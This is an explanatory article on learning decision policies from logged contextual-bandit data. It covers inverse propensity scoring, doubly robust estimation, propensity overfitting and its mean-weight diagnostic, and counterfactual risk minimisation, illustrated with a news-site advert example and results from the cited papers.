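# Propensity overfitting and counterfactual risk minimisation: learning from logged data with importance weights

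## What is logged data, and how do importance weights correct it?

Propensity overfitting is an error that can arise when a computer system learns to make decisions from records of another system's decisions. Advertising platforms, search engines and recommendation services keep such records: the information the system had about a user, what it showed, and what the user did next. The records cost little to collect, and a company can learn from them without testing every new idea on live users. However, they reflect the old system's choices. The standard correction gives each record an importance weight, which is large if the new system would have made the recorded choice more often than the old one did. A learning algorithm can lower its estimated losses by exploiting these weights, without making better decisions. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) proposed one remedy in *Counterfactual Risk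 Minimization*, which is to penalise the uncertainty of the estimate. They named the error in the same year.

### The contextual bandit

Researchers call the underlying setting a contextual bandit. On each round, a context x arrives, a policy picks an action a, and the system observes the loss δ of that action only. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose players learn only about the lever they just pulled.

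A news website shows each visitor one of two adverts, for running shoes or for a novel. The context is the page, sports or books. The loss is 0 if the visitor clicks and 1 if not. A policy gives each advert a probability of being shown on each page. The *logging policy*, π₀, is the policy the site used to collect its data. On the sports page it showed the shoes with probability 0.8 and the novel with probability 0.2; on the books page it showed each with probability 0.5. Each record's *propensity*, p, is the probability that π₀ gave to the advert it showed.

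The site's owner is now considering a different rule, the *target policy* π, which would show the novel on 40 per cent of sports pages and 90 per cent of books pages. What the owner wants to know is its *risk*, the expected loss if the site deployed it:

R(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a|x) δ(x,a) ]

The expectation E is taken over contexts and the sum over actions. In this example, the risk is the share of visits that end without a click.

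Averaging the logged losses estimates the risk of π₀ rather than the risk of the new policy. Swaminathan and Joachims describe the log as both biased and incomplete. It is biased because it over-represents the adverts that π₀ favoured, and incomplete because it doesn't show whether a visitor who ignored the shoes would have clicked on the novel. Ordinary supervised learning has neither problem, because a correct label lets the learner work out the loss of every possible answer. The owner could try the new policy on real visitors in an A/B test, but every candidate policy would need its own experiment.

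### Inverse propensity scoring

There is a way to get the risk of π out of data from π₀. Suppose that π₀ gives every action some positive probability in every context. Then each term of the sum can take a factor of π₀(a|x) above and below the line:

R(π) = E[ Σₐ π₀(a|x) · (π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) · δ(x,a) ]

Nothing has changed in value. But a sum that counts each action in proportion to π₀(a|x) is an average over actions drawn from the logging policy, and the log consists of exactly such draws. Write w for the ratio π(a|x) / π₀(a|x), the *importance weight*. The risk of the target policy is then the expected value of w times δ under the logging policy, and the natural estimate is the average over the n records:

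R̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ δᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / pᵢ

This is *inverse propensity scoring*, or IPS. It is unbiased for any policy fixed in advance. For such a policy, each product wᵢδᵢ has expected value R(π), by the line above. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so R̂(π) also has expected value R(π), whatever the size of the log.

If every loss is set to 1, the same argument shows that the weights have expected value 1. On the sports page, 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1. The *mean weight* of a log, Ŝ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ, therefore also has expected value 1 for every fixed policy. In any particular log it usually differs from 1, as *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) points out, and many of the problems discussed later start from this difference.

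Here is the calculation on a log of five visits.

| Visit | Page | Advert shown | Propensity p | Target probability | Weight w | Loss δ | w × δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sports | Shoes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Sports | Shoes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Sports | Novel | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Books | Shoes | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | Books | Novel | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 0 | 0 |

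The last column adds up to 1.70, so the IPS estimate is 1.70 / 5 = 0.34. The plain average of the losses is 0.6. Both clicks came from the novel, which the target policy would show more often, so the weights give those visits more influence. The weights add up to 5.5, so the mean weight is 1.1.

### Support and recorded propensities

The derivation divides by π₀(a|x), so it fails wherever that probability is zero. Suppose the site had never shown the novel on its sports page. The target policy would show it there on 40 per cent of visits, but the log would have no record of how such visits end. The IPS estimate would leave these visits out of the sum, which amounts to assuming that they all end in a click. Because that 40 per cent is missing, the weights on sports pages would average 0.6 instead of 1.

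Swaminathan and Joachims note that without full *support*, meaning that the logging policy gives every action a positive probability, it is easy to construct cases where learning stays sub-optimal however large the log grows. To evaluate one given policy, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, require only that the logging policy sometimes takes each action that the target policy might take. Learning needs the stronger condition because the learner could end up with any policy. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) still gives the support requirement as a reason why standard estimators can assess only actions that the logging policy explored sufficiently.

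The formula also needs the propensities, and it is safest to record them when the system makes each choice. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl et al., 2010) uses an advertising log with no recorded propensities, from a system that might have picked each advert without any randomness. It estimates the propensities from how often each advert appeared with given features over the whole period. For example, if a site always shows shoes on Monday and the novel on Tuesday, and both days bring the same number of similar visitors, the site is equivalent to one that tosses a fair coin.

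When a propensity is small, even a small error in estimating it can cause a large error in the IPS estimate. Suppose an advert has a true propensity of 0.02, nobody ever clicks on it, and the target policy would always show it. The true risk is 1, but if an analyst estimates the propensity as 0.01, the IPS estimates will average 2.

### How far the weights spread

Being unbiased means only that the errors cancel over many hypothetical logs. The owner has one log, and how far its estimate strays depends on how much the weights vary. Since their expected value is 1,

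Var(w) = E[w²] − (E[w])² = E[w²] − 1

This quantity also measures the distance between the two policies. Expanding the square gives E[(w − 1)²] = E[w²] − 2E[w] + 1 = E[w²] − 1, and the left-hand side, written out in full, is

E[ Σₐ (π(a|x) − π₀(a|x))² / π₀(a|x) ]

Statisticians call the variance of the weights, E[w²] − 1, the *chi-squared divergence* of π from π₀. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) uses this identity to relate the number of samples the method needs to the divergence. The divergence is zero when the policies agree, and large when the target policy favours actions that the logging policy rarely chose, because the weights divide by π₀. For the news site, if half the visits go to each page, E[w²] is 1.445, so the variance is 0.445, which is small.

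The variance of the IPS estimate is Var(wδ)/n. If every loss lies between −1 and 1, this is at most E[w²]/n, where E[w²] is one plus the divergence and n is the number of records. A policy with twice the E[w²] therefore needs up to twice the data for the same assurance. Agapiou and colleagues show that E[w²] multiplies across independent components, so it grows quickly when an action has many parts. Ten independent choices like the news site's would raise it from 1.445 to about 40. Language models are an extreme case because they build a response from hundreds of small choices.

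A common summary is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision. If weighting inflates the variance by a factor of 1 + Var(w), then n records are worth about n / (1 + Var(w)), or n / E[w²]. Replacing expectations by averages from the log, and allowing for a mean weight other than 1, turns this into

(Σw)² / Σw²

For the five visits, the effective sample size is 5.5² / 8.405, or about 3.6. It lies between 1 and n, equalling n when all the weights are the same and approaching 1 when one record has nearly all the weight.

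*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) works through the full derivation of the formula and criticises it. The derivation rests on several approximations and drops the losses, so the same weights can suit one loss function and be disastrous for another. The formula also never falls below 1, even when the true variance is infinite. More important for this subject, multiplying every weight by 0.1 doesn't change the effective sample size, so it can be as high as possible even when the mean weight is 0.1. A low effective sample size is therefore a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high one is only weak evidence that the estimate is reliable.

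### Clipping

The simplest way to limit the variance is *clipping*, which replaces each weight w by the smaller of w and some cap M. Consider an advert with propensity 0.001 that the target policy would show half the time, and suppose again that nobody clicks on it. Its weight is 500, and it adds 0.5 to the target policy's true risk. The advert appears once on average in a log of 1,000 records, and not at all in about 37 per cent of such logs. Its contribution to the IPS estimate is right on average, but has a standard error of about 0.5. A cap of 10 reduces the standard error to about 0.01, but also reduces the average contribution from the correct 0.5 to 0.01.

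In that example, clipping makes a bad policy look good. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the same cap is conservative because it can only lower a policy's estimated value. Strehl and colleagues proved this for a closely related threshold on the propensities. Choosing M is a matter of judgement. In their experiments, Swaminathan and Joachims set it to the ratio of the 90th percentile of the logged propensities to the 10th.

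### Using a model of the loss

An analyst can also do without weights. The *direct method* fits a model δ̂(x,a) that predicts the loss of any action in any context, then averages its predictions over what the target policy would do:

R̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) δ̂(xᵢ,a)

Suppose a crude model of the news site predicts a loss of 0.7 for the shoes and 0.3 for the novel, whatever the page. The direct method then estimates an average loss of 0.46 over the five visits. This estimate has low variance because it doesn't divide by small propensities, but it can be poor if the model is inaccurate for the actions the new policy chooses. Strehl and colleagues describe a log with a million records of one action and a hundred of another. A regression on that log will fit the common action well at the expense of the rare one, which the new policy may well choose.

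The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights only to correct its mistakes:

R̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) δ̂(xᵢ,a) + wᵢ (δᵢ − δ̂(xᵢ,aᵢ)) ]

On the five visits the corrections average −0.126, which brings 0.46 down to 0.334, close to the IPS figure. The name "doubly robust" comes from a result about bias in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011). The bias of the direct method is the average error of the loss model. The bias of IPS is the average of the true loss times the relative error in the propensity. The bias of the doubly robust estimator is the average product of the two errors, so it is zero if either the model or the propensities are exactly right. If the model is off by 0.1 everywhere and the propensities are off by 10 per cent, the bias is 0.01. The variance also tends to fall, provided the model is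 reasonable, because the weights multiply prediction errors instead of whole losses.

### Testing on hidden labels

Real logs are poorly suited to testing these methods, because nobody knows the true risk of a policy that never ran. Researchers therefore use *supervised-to-bandit conversion*, which builds an artificial log from an ordinary labelled dataset. They choose a logging policy, draw one answer from it for each example, and compute that answer's loss against the correct label. The log stores the example, the answer, the loss and the propensity, but not the label. The method being tested is given only this log, while the experimenter can use the labels to calculate the true risk of any policy on held-out data.

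Experimenters can make the logging policy as simple or as demanding as they like. Swaminathan and Joachims trained theirs on 5 per cent of the labelled data and ran it over each dataset four times. One of their datasets has 14 yes-or-no labels per example, so there are 16,384 possible answers, and each record gives the loss for only one. Dudík and colleagues instead drew answers uniformly at random. They took nine public classification datasets, trained a classifier on full labels for each, and compared three estimates of its error rate with the true rate over 500 artificial logs. The table gives the typical size of the mistake (root mean squared error) on four of the nine datasets.

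| Dataset | Examples | Direct method | IPS | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 214 | 0.147 | 0.194 | 0.142 |
| Ecoli | 336 | 0.129 | 0.137 | 0.101 |
| Optdigits | 5,620 | 0.175 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Letter | 20,000 | 0.213 | 0.049 | 0.030 |

The direct method's error was almost entirely bias, because its linear loss model was too simple for the task, and this error persisted on the larger datasets. IPS did even worse on the two smallest datasets, where its variance outweighed the direct method's bias. The doubly robust estimator was best or tied for best on eight of the nine datasets.

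Conversion makes the methods look somewhat better than they would on real logs, because the propensities are exact, the experimenter controls how full the support is, and the loss follows from the label without noise. A method may therefore do well under these conditions and still struggle on a real log, but if it fails under them, it is unlikely to do well there.

### Evaluating one policy, searching over many

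The proof that IPS is unbiased assumes π was fixed before anyone looked at the log, but learning uses the log to choose π. Suppose 100 policies all have a true risk of 0.5, and their estimates have independent, roughly normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the lowest of them will average about 0.25. An analyst who picks that policy and trusts its estimate will, on average, put its risk at about half its true value.

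When the set of policies is finite, a bound derived by Strehl and colleagues limits how far the chosen policy's average reward can fall below the best available. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, shrinks as the number of records increases, and is inversely proportional to the smallest propensity allowed. With a thousand policies, a million records, and known propensities of at least 0.01, the gap is at most about 0.46 with 95 per cent confidence, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst-case figure and typical results should be better, but it is a weak guarantee for a million records.

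Dudík and colleagues also trained new classifiers on their artificial logs. On Optdigits, a set of handwritten digits, IPS and the doubly robust estimator had been equally accurate at evaluating a fixed classifier. But when the same learning algorithm used each estimator to train a new classifier, the one trained with IPS misclassified 64 per cent of test examples and the one trained with the doubly robust estimator 9 per cent.

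The errors in the example of the 100 policies were due to chance. With importance weights, the learner can partly control the errors, because the policy it is adjusting supplies the numerator of every weight. Propensity overfitting occurs when the learner lowers its estimated risk by changing the weights alone.

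## What is propensity overfitting?

*The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) illustrates propensity overfitting with a small artificial example. The losses contain no noise and the logging policy chooses every action with equal probability, so neither noisy losses nor uneven logging causes the overfitting.

### A policy that memorises the log

There are k contexts and k actions, both numbered from 1 to k. In each context, the action with the same number is the right one and has a loss of −2, while every other action has a loss of −1. All contexts are equally likely, and the logging policy picks its action uniformly at random, so every record has a propensity of 1/k. The learner may choose any deterministic policy, which assigns one action to each context. Risk ranges from −2 for the policy that always picks the right action to −1 for policies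 that never pick it.

Take k = 100 and a log of ten records, each from a different context. (Ten random draws from 100 contexts are all different about 63 per cent of the time.) Now consider a policy that memorises the log: in each of those ten contexts, it repeats the logged action. It gives that action a probability of 1 where the logging policy gave it 1/100, so all ten weights are 100. If none of the logged actions was the matching one, every loss is −1, and the IPS estimate is

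(1/10) × 10 × 100 × (−1) = −100

No policy has a true risk below −2. The memorising policy's true risk is well above that, because it picks a wrong action in every context that the log covers. Its choices in the other 90 contexts don't affect the estimate. If they are wrong too, its true risk is −1.

Repeated contexts weaken the effect but do not remove it. A deterministic policy can repeat only one logged action per context, so with l distinct contexts among n records, some policy has an estimate of −k × l/n or lower. With k = 100, nine distinct contexts in ten records still allow an estimate of −90 or lower.

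The learner goes wrong only if the memorising policy also beats the best policy on the same log. Swaminathan and Joachims argue that it almost always does because the best policy's estimate concentrates around −2, but with ten records the estimate does not concentrate there. The best policy has a weight of 100 on any record where the logged action matches the context, and 0 on all others. Each record matches with probability 1/100, so about 90 per cent of logs (0.99¹⁰) contain no match and give an estimate of 0. About 9 per cent contain one match and give an estimate of −20. The estimator is unbiased, so its average over all logs is −2, but no single log of ten records gives an estimate near −2.

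In the reviews that NIPS (now NeurIPS) published with *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, a reviewer questioned this step. The authors replied that they meant "around -2 or larger", and in any case much larger than −k. That is correct for the 90 per cent of logs with no match, but it does not account for the estimates of −20. The published paper kept the original wording.

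The conclusion still holds. Suppose that the ten logged contexts are distinct and that m of the logged actions match the best policy's. The best policy's estimate is −20m, and the memorising policy's is −100 − 10m, which is lower unless all ten actions match. The probability of that is 1 in 10²⁰. On a larger log, the original wording becomes roughly accurate too. With 1,000 records, the best policy's estimate averages −2 with a standard deviation of about 0.6. The log will almost certainly cover all 100 contexts, so some memorising policy has an estimate of −10 or lower.

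### Adding 2 to every loss

One way to try to avoid the problem is to add 2 to every loss, so that the right action has a loss of 0 and every other action has a loss of 1. In supervised learning, this would not change which policy has the lowest average loss. Here it raises the memorising policy's estimate from −100 to 100, so the learner will no longer choose it.

The learner can still get a low estimate without finding a good policy, now by avoiding the logged actions. If a policy takes any action other than the logged one in each of the ten contexts, all its weights are 0, so its estimate is 0. About 90 per cent of all deterministic policies do this, and they all have the same estimate as the best policy. A policy picked at random from among them would have a true risk of about 0.99 on average, which is no better than guessing.

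The table compares three policies on a log of ten distinct contexts with no matching actions.

| Policy | Mean weight | True risk | Estimate | True risk, losses + 2 | Estimate, losses + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the matching action | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats the logged actions, wrong elsewhere | 100 | −1 | −100 | 1 | 100 |
| Avoids the logged actions, wrong everywhere | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

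Propensity overfitting takes two forms, depending on the sign of the losses. When losses are negative, any extra weight lowers the estimate, so the learner raises the probability of the logged actions, good and bad alike, and pushes the mean weight above 1. When losses are positive, any extra weight raises the estimate, so the learner lowers the probability of the logged actions and pushes the mean weight towards 0.

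Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, proved the over-representing case for translation systems that learn from users' feedback. If every logged reward (a loss with the sign reversed) is positive, the IPS estimate is highest for a system that gives every logged translation a probability of 1, because raising any lower probability to 1 increases that record's term in the sum. A system that reached this optimum would give bad logged translations the same probability as good ones.

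Swaminathan and Joachims had already described the avoiding case in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*. They pointed out that when losses are positive, a policy that avoids every logged action gets the lowest possible risk estimate, 0, with no variance, even if the learner clips the weights. They explained that the training objective is then a lower bound on the risk, whereas a cautious learner needs an upper bound. They advised rescaling losses to run from −1 to 0, with the worst possible loss at 0. The later paper showed that negative losses can also lead to propensity overfitting.

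That paper also concludes that the overfitting occurs however one transforms the loss, but its example doesn't support so broad a claim. Adding 1 instead of 2 gives losses of −1 for the right action and 0 for every other, which is the scaling that the earlier paper recommends. The learner then gains nothing by repeating a wrong action and does worse if it avoids a right one. But this works so well only because the example has just two loss values. Suppose each context also had a mediocre action with a loss of −0.5. Whenever the log contained only that action for a context, the learner would give it a probability of 1, even though a better action was available.

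### Equivariance

The two versions of the example differ only by a constant, and a line of algebra shows what the constant does. If C is added to every loss, the estimate becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (δᵢ + C) = R̂(π) + C × Ŝ

Adding a constant C to every loss raises the true risk by C, but it raises the IPS estimate by C times the mean weight. An estimator is *equivariant* if its estimate also rises by exactly C, and IPS has this property only on logs where the mean weight is exactly 1. On the news site's five-visit log, where the mean weight was 1.1, adding 1 to every loss would raise the estimate from 0.34 to 1.44 instead of 1.34. For the memorising policy, adding 2 raised the estimate by 200.

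Statisticians knew about this defect long before anyone trained policies with IPS. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, warned that the sum of the weights can dominate an estimate, particularly when the quantity being averaged is nearly constant. In one simulation, he used 40 weighted draws to estimate the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326, which is 0.01, and the typical error was about 0.003. When he used the same method to estimate the probability that it does not exceed 2.326, which is 0.99, the typical error was about 2. The two probabilities add up to 1, so an equivariant method would estimate both equally well. IPS did well on the first because the quantity it averaged was 0 on most draws, so the weights on those draws had no effect.

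Medical and social researchers face the same difficulty when they use inverse propensity weights to compare a treated group with an untreated one. Adding a constant to everyone's outcome should not change the effect of the treatment, but *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that it changes the estimate, because the average weights in the two groups are separate estimates of 1 and usually differ.

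One of the NIPS reviewers called the claim of an anomaly "technically incorrect", but the anomaly can occur because a learner has only one log and can choose a policy whose mean weight on that log is far from 1. The objection would be fair if it concerned the average over all possible logs. The expected value of the mean weight is 1, so the estimate moves by C on average, as it should.

Clipping doesn't restore equivariance. In the example every weight is either 0 or 100, so a cap of 10 divides every estimate by 10. The memorising policy's estimate becomes −10, which is still impossibly low. The avoiding policies' estimates don't change, because their weights are all 0, and the ranking of the policies stays the same. Clipping also removes the equivariance that unclipped IPS has on average. With the cap, the expected mean weight of every deterministic policy is 0.1, so adding 2 to the losses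 raises the estimate by only 0.2 on average. Swaminathan and Joachims likewise say that the various schemes for capping weights make the problem worse.

### Loss overfitting and high variance

Swaminathan and Joachims contrast propensity overfitting with *loss overfitting*, the familiar kind, in which a flexible learner fits accidental patterns of low loss. Suppose a site chooses which of two adverts to show by tossing a fair coin, and visitors click half the time whichever advert they see. A policy that repeats the logged advert for each visitor who clicked, and switches for each visitor who didn't, has an estimated loss of 0 but a true loss of 0.5. Its mean weight is still about 1, because about half the records get a weight of 2 and the rest get 0.

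The memorising policy's error is different. The losses in its log are accurate and all bad, but its estimate is low because IPS multiplies each loss by 100. The estimate can also fall further than in supervised learning, where an overfitted average can't be lower than the lowest possible loss, which would be −2 here. The IPS estimate can reach −k, and k can be arbitrarily large.

Another NIPS reviewer asked how propensity overfitting related to high variance, since both seem to arise when the log shows too few of the actions the new policy would take. In the example, variance can't explain why one policy looks better than another, because all the propensities are equal and the weights of every deterministic policy therefore have the same variance, 99. If an analyst picks a deterministic policy before seeing the log, it has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of agreeing with all ten records. But there are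 10²⁰⁰ deterministic policies, so 10¹⁸⁰ of them agree with any log of ten distinct contexts, and a learner that searches for the lowest estimate will find one.

The same thing can happen when variance is negligible. Suppose the site has logged a million visitors, no two of them alike, again choosing between two adverts by tossing a fair coin. For each visitor, the better advert has a loss of −2 and the other has a loss of −1. No weight can exceed 2, and the estimate for any deterministic policy fixed in advance has a standard error of at most 0.002, so the best policy's estimate will be very close to −2. For a policy that repeats every logged advert, every weight is 2 and the average logged loss is about −1.5, so its estimate is about −3. If the same visitors came back, its average loss would still be about −1.5, no better than choosing by coin toss.

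Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2020) also treat the two problems as distinct in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*. They note that when a policy is flexible enough to fit each record separately, the best fit doesn't depend on the size of the weights. In the coin example, every loss is negative, so the learner minimises its estimated loss by giving every logged advert a probability of 1, whether the resulting weight is 2 or 200. High variance can make the overfitted estimate more extreme, but reducing the variance doesn't remove the incentive to overfit.

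Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out as well that the 2015 paper never formally defines propensity overfitting, and they go on to offer a formal account of their own, based on what they call bandit error. The paper offers the example, an informal description and a diagnostic. A precise definition would have to say how much of an estimate's error comes from the weights, and there is no unique answer. For any constant c,

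R̂(π) − R(π) = [ (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (δᵢ − c) − (R(π) − c) ] + c (Ŝ − 1)

The last term depends on the losses only through the choice of c. If the memorising policy is wrong everywhere, its error is −99. With c = −1, the last term is −99 and the bracket is 0. With c = −2, the last term is −198 and the bracket is +99. The idea is clear enough in extreme cases, but an ordinary trained policy may well combine both kinds of overfitting in proportions that depend on the arbitrary choice of c.

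### The mean weight as a diagnostic

Swaminathan and Joachims propose detecting propensity overfitting by measuring how far the mean importance weight is from its expected value of 1. The policies they trained with IPS on four datasets had mean weights ranging from almost 0 to more than 5. The check is easy because it needs only the weights, which the analyst has already computed.

In the example with ten records, the best policy usually has a mean weight of 0, just like a policy that avoids the log on purpose. An analyst can judge a deviation from 1 by comparing it with the standard deviation of the mean weight for a fixed policy, √(Var(w)/n), which is about 3.1 here. A mean weight of 0 is only a third of a standard deviation below 1, too small a difference to be informative, while the memorising policy's 100 is more than 30 standard deviations above 1. With 1,000 records, the standard deviation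 falls to about 0.3, so a mean weight of 0 becomes suspicious too.

The analyst has to calculate Var(w) from the two policies' probabilities, because the logged weights can be misleading. All ten of the memorising policy's weights are 100, so their sample variance is zero and the effective sample size is ten, the highest possible. Both figures would make the estimate look unusually reliable.

In real logs, the mean weight can fall below 1 without any overfitting. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, computed mean weights on over 100 million advertising records from the company Criteo, where the logging policy chose which products to put in a banner. One policy they evaluated chose products uniformly at random. It involved no learning, so it couldn't have overfitted, yet its mean weight was 0.982 for banners with one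 product and 0.931 for banners with two. Both 99 per cent confidence intervals excluded 1. The likely reason is that a few extremely rare banners have very large weights, and most logs contain too few of them. A mean weight somewhat below 1 may therefore show only that a policy is far from the logging policy. It can also mean that the system recorded its propensities incorrectly, which Lefortier and colleagues were checking for. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) notes that there is no precise guideline for how large a deviation should lead an analyst to reject an estimate.

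A mean weight of 1 doesn't show that an estimate is sound, either. The policy that was fitted to random clicks had a mean weight of about 1. The mean weight can also be close to 1 when unrecorded information biases the estimate. Suppose a site showed umbrellas mostly on rainy days but didn't record the weather, and an analyst estimated the propensities by counting how often each advert appeared. Most of the logged umbrella adverts would come from days when people wanted umbrellas, so the estimate for a policy that always shows them would be too favourable. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) proves that in cases like this the mean weight still has an expected value of 1 for every target policy.

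## How does counterfactual risk minimisation choose a policy?

The mean weight can reveal an overfitted policy after training, but it doesn't help the learner choose a better one. In counterfactual risk minimisation (CRM), the learner adds a margin for uncertainty to each policy's estimated risk and picks the policy with the lowest total. Swaminathan and Joachims designed CRM to deal with variance, some months before they described propensity overfitting. Combined with a rescaling of the losses, CRM stops the learner from avoiding the logged actions, but it does much less to stop the learner from over-representing them.

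### Why uncertainty should count against a policy

IPS risk estimates are far more precise for some policies than for others. Suppose a learner compares two policies using a log of 10,000 records with losses between −1 and 0. Policy A stays close to the logging policy, and its estimate is −0.50 with a standard error of 0.005. Policy B often takes actions that the logging policy rarely chose, and its estimate is −0.55 with a standard error of 0.1. A learner that minimises only the estimate picks B, although B's true risk could easily be −0.40. Adding two standard errors to each estimate gives −0.49 for A and −0.35 for B, so a learner that minimises this sum picks A.

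This caution can help even though an imprecise estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Maurer and Pontil (2009) show why in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, which applies the same caution to ordinary supervised learning. Their example has two predictors. One always has a loss of exactly 0.5, while the other has a loss of 0 or 1 and is slightly worse on average. Suppose the second predictor's average loss is 0.51 and the learner sees 2,500 examples. The second predictor's sample average then has a standard error of 0.01 and falls below 0.5 about 16 per cent of the time, so a learner that compares averages chooses wrongly that often. A learner that first adds two standard errors to each average chooses wrongly only about 0.1 per cent of the time.

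Maurer and Pontil also simulated a choice among 500 predictors. The penalty consistently led to better choices, but the gain was small compared with the best predictor's risk of about 0.25. They warned that the penalty does harm when the better predictors have larger variances. They considered this situation somewhat unnatural, but it is much more to be expected with importance weights, which give imprecise estimates for policies far from the logging policy. If the logging policy is poor, these distant policies are often the good ones, and the penalty keeps the learner close to the poor policy until the log is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

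### The bound

CRM takes its margin from a generalisation bound, which limits how far the true risk can exceed the estimate for all the policies in a class at once. The bound therefore also covers the policy that the learner picks using the log.

Write uᵢ = δᵢ × min(M, wᵢ) for the clipped, weighted loss of record i. The average of the uᵢ is the clipped IPS estimate, R̂ᴹ(π), and Var(u) is their sample variance. If all losses lie between −1 and 0 and the log has at least 16 records, then with probability at least 1 − γ, every policy π in the class satisfies

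R(π) ≤ R̂ᴹ(π) + √(18 Var(u) Q / n) + 15 M Q / (n − 1), where Q = log(10 N / γ)

The second term is the margin for variance, which differs from policy to policy. The third term, which is the same for every policy, allows for the chance that the log has missed some rare records with large weights, which would make both the estimate and the sample variance misleading.

N, the capacity of the policy class, measures how many different ways its policies can fit a log. On any set of 2n records, each policy produces a list of weighted losses, each divided by M. Two lists count as the same if they differ by no more than 1/n on every record. N, known to statisticians as a covering number, is the number of lists needed to represent the whole class, for the set of 2n records that makes this number largest. A class of 1,000 policies has a capacity of at most 1,000, and an infinite class can have a finite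 capacity if many of its policies produce almost identical losses.

For example, with 1,000 policies, a million records, a cap of 100 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, Q is at most 12.2 and the third term is about 0.018. The second term is about 0.015 for a policy whose weighted losses have a variance of 1, and about 0.147 for one with a variance of 99, so the higher-variance policy's total margin is five times as large. London and Sandler (2018) note in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* that when the variance is small enough, the third term dominates and the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/n, much faster than the usual 1/√n.

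Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) prove the bound in *Batch Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback through Counterfactual Risk Minimization* by adapting a theorem by Maurer and Pontil. That theorem applies to losses between 0 and 1, but uᵢ lies between −M and 0, so they apply it to 1 + uᵢ/M. Multiplying the result by M restores the original scale and puts the factor M into the third term. This bounds the clipped risk, which is the expected value of u. Because no loss is positive, capping a weight can only raise uᵢ or leave it unchanged. The true risk is therefore no higher than the clipped risk, so the bound also holds for the true risk.

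### The training objective

Nobody can minimise this bound directly, because N is too hard to compute. But the third term is the same for every policy in the class and doesn't affect which one has the lowest total. The factor 18Q in the second term is also the same for every policy, so Swaminathan and Joachims replaced its square root with a number λ that the analyst chooses. The learner then minimises

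R̂ᴹ(π) + λ √(Var(u) / n)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. (Work on baselines uses the same letter for something else, a constant subtracted from the losses.) Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary IPS learning with clipped weights. The method's name refers to structural risk minimisation, an older principle in supervised learning that also picks the hypothesis with the lowest upper bound on its risk.

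The theorem would require λ to be at least 9.8 for 95 per cent confidence, even for a class with a single policy. In their experiments, Swaminathan and Joachims instead tried values of λ that increased by factors of ten and kept the one whose policy had the lowest IPS estimate on a held-out quarter of the log. The objective therefore has the same form as the bound but is not equal to it. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) still uses this form, combining clipped weights with a penalty on the empirical variance, but it subtracts 1 from each weight after clipping.

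### Shifting the losses

The theorem requires losses between −1 and 0. Any bounded loss can meet this condition if the analyst subtracts the worst possible loss and divides by the range:

δ′ = (δ − δ_max) / (δ_max − δ_min)

For the news site, a click becomes −1 and a visit without a click becomes 0.

IPS in effect assumes a loss of 0 for actions that the log doesn't contain, which was the best possible loss before the shift and is the worst after it. If the site had never shown the novel on its sports page, IPS would now count each time a new policy showed it there as a failure instead of a click. Swaminathan and Joachims call this assumption very conservative and expect later work to relax it.

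The shift also makes clipping safe, because any error from clipping now makes a policy look worse than it is, which is the right direction for a cautious learner. In the earlier example, a cap of 10 hid the losses from a rarely logged advert that the target policy would show half the time. After the shift, an advert that nobody clicks on has a loss of 0 with or without the cap, so the cap hides nothing. If everybody clicked on the same advert, it should contribute −0.5 to the target policy's risk, but with the cap it would contribute only −0.01 on average.

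When the losses are shifted to be negative, a policy that avoids every logged action still has an estimate of 0, but this is the worst possible estimate instead of the best. In their paper on the self-normalised estimator, Swaminathan and Joachims measured how much the shift matters by training the same CRM algorithm on positive and on negative losses. One of their datasets, TMC, has 22 yes-or-no labels per example, and the loss is the number of wrong labels. With positive losses, the learned policy got 17.3 labels wrong on average, while tossing a coin for each label would get 11 wrong. Its mean weight was 0.000, so it gave almost no probability to the logged answers. With negative losses, it got 2.2 labels wrong. On LYRL, a dataset with four labels, it got 2.4 wrong with positive losses and 0.9 with negative losses.

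### Over-representation remains

With negative losses, the learner can still lower its estimate by adding weight to any record whose loss isn't 0. It did so in the same experiment, where the mean weights with negative losses were 2.80 on TMC and 1.23 on LYRL. Swaminathan and Joachims also noticed that training led to very large parameters, which they attributed to the learner pushing the probability of every logged answer with a negative loss towards 1. Their later algorithm, Norm-POEM, deals with this by replacing the IPS estimate with a self-normalised one.

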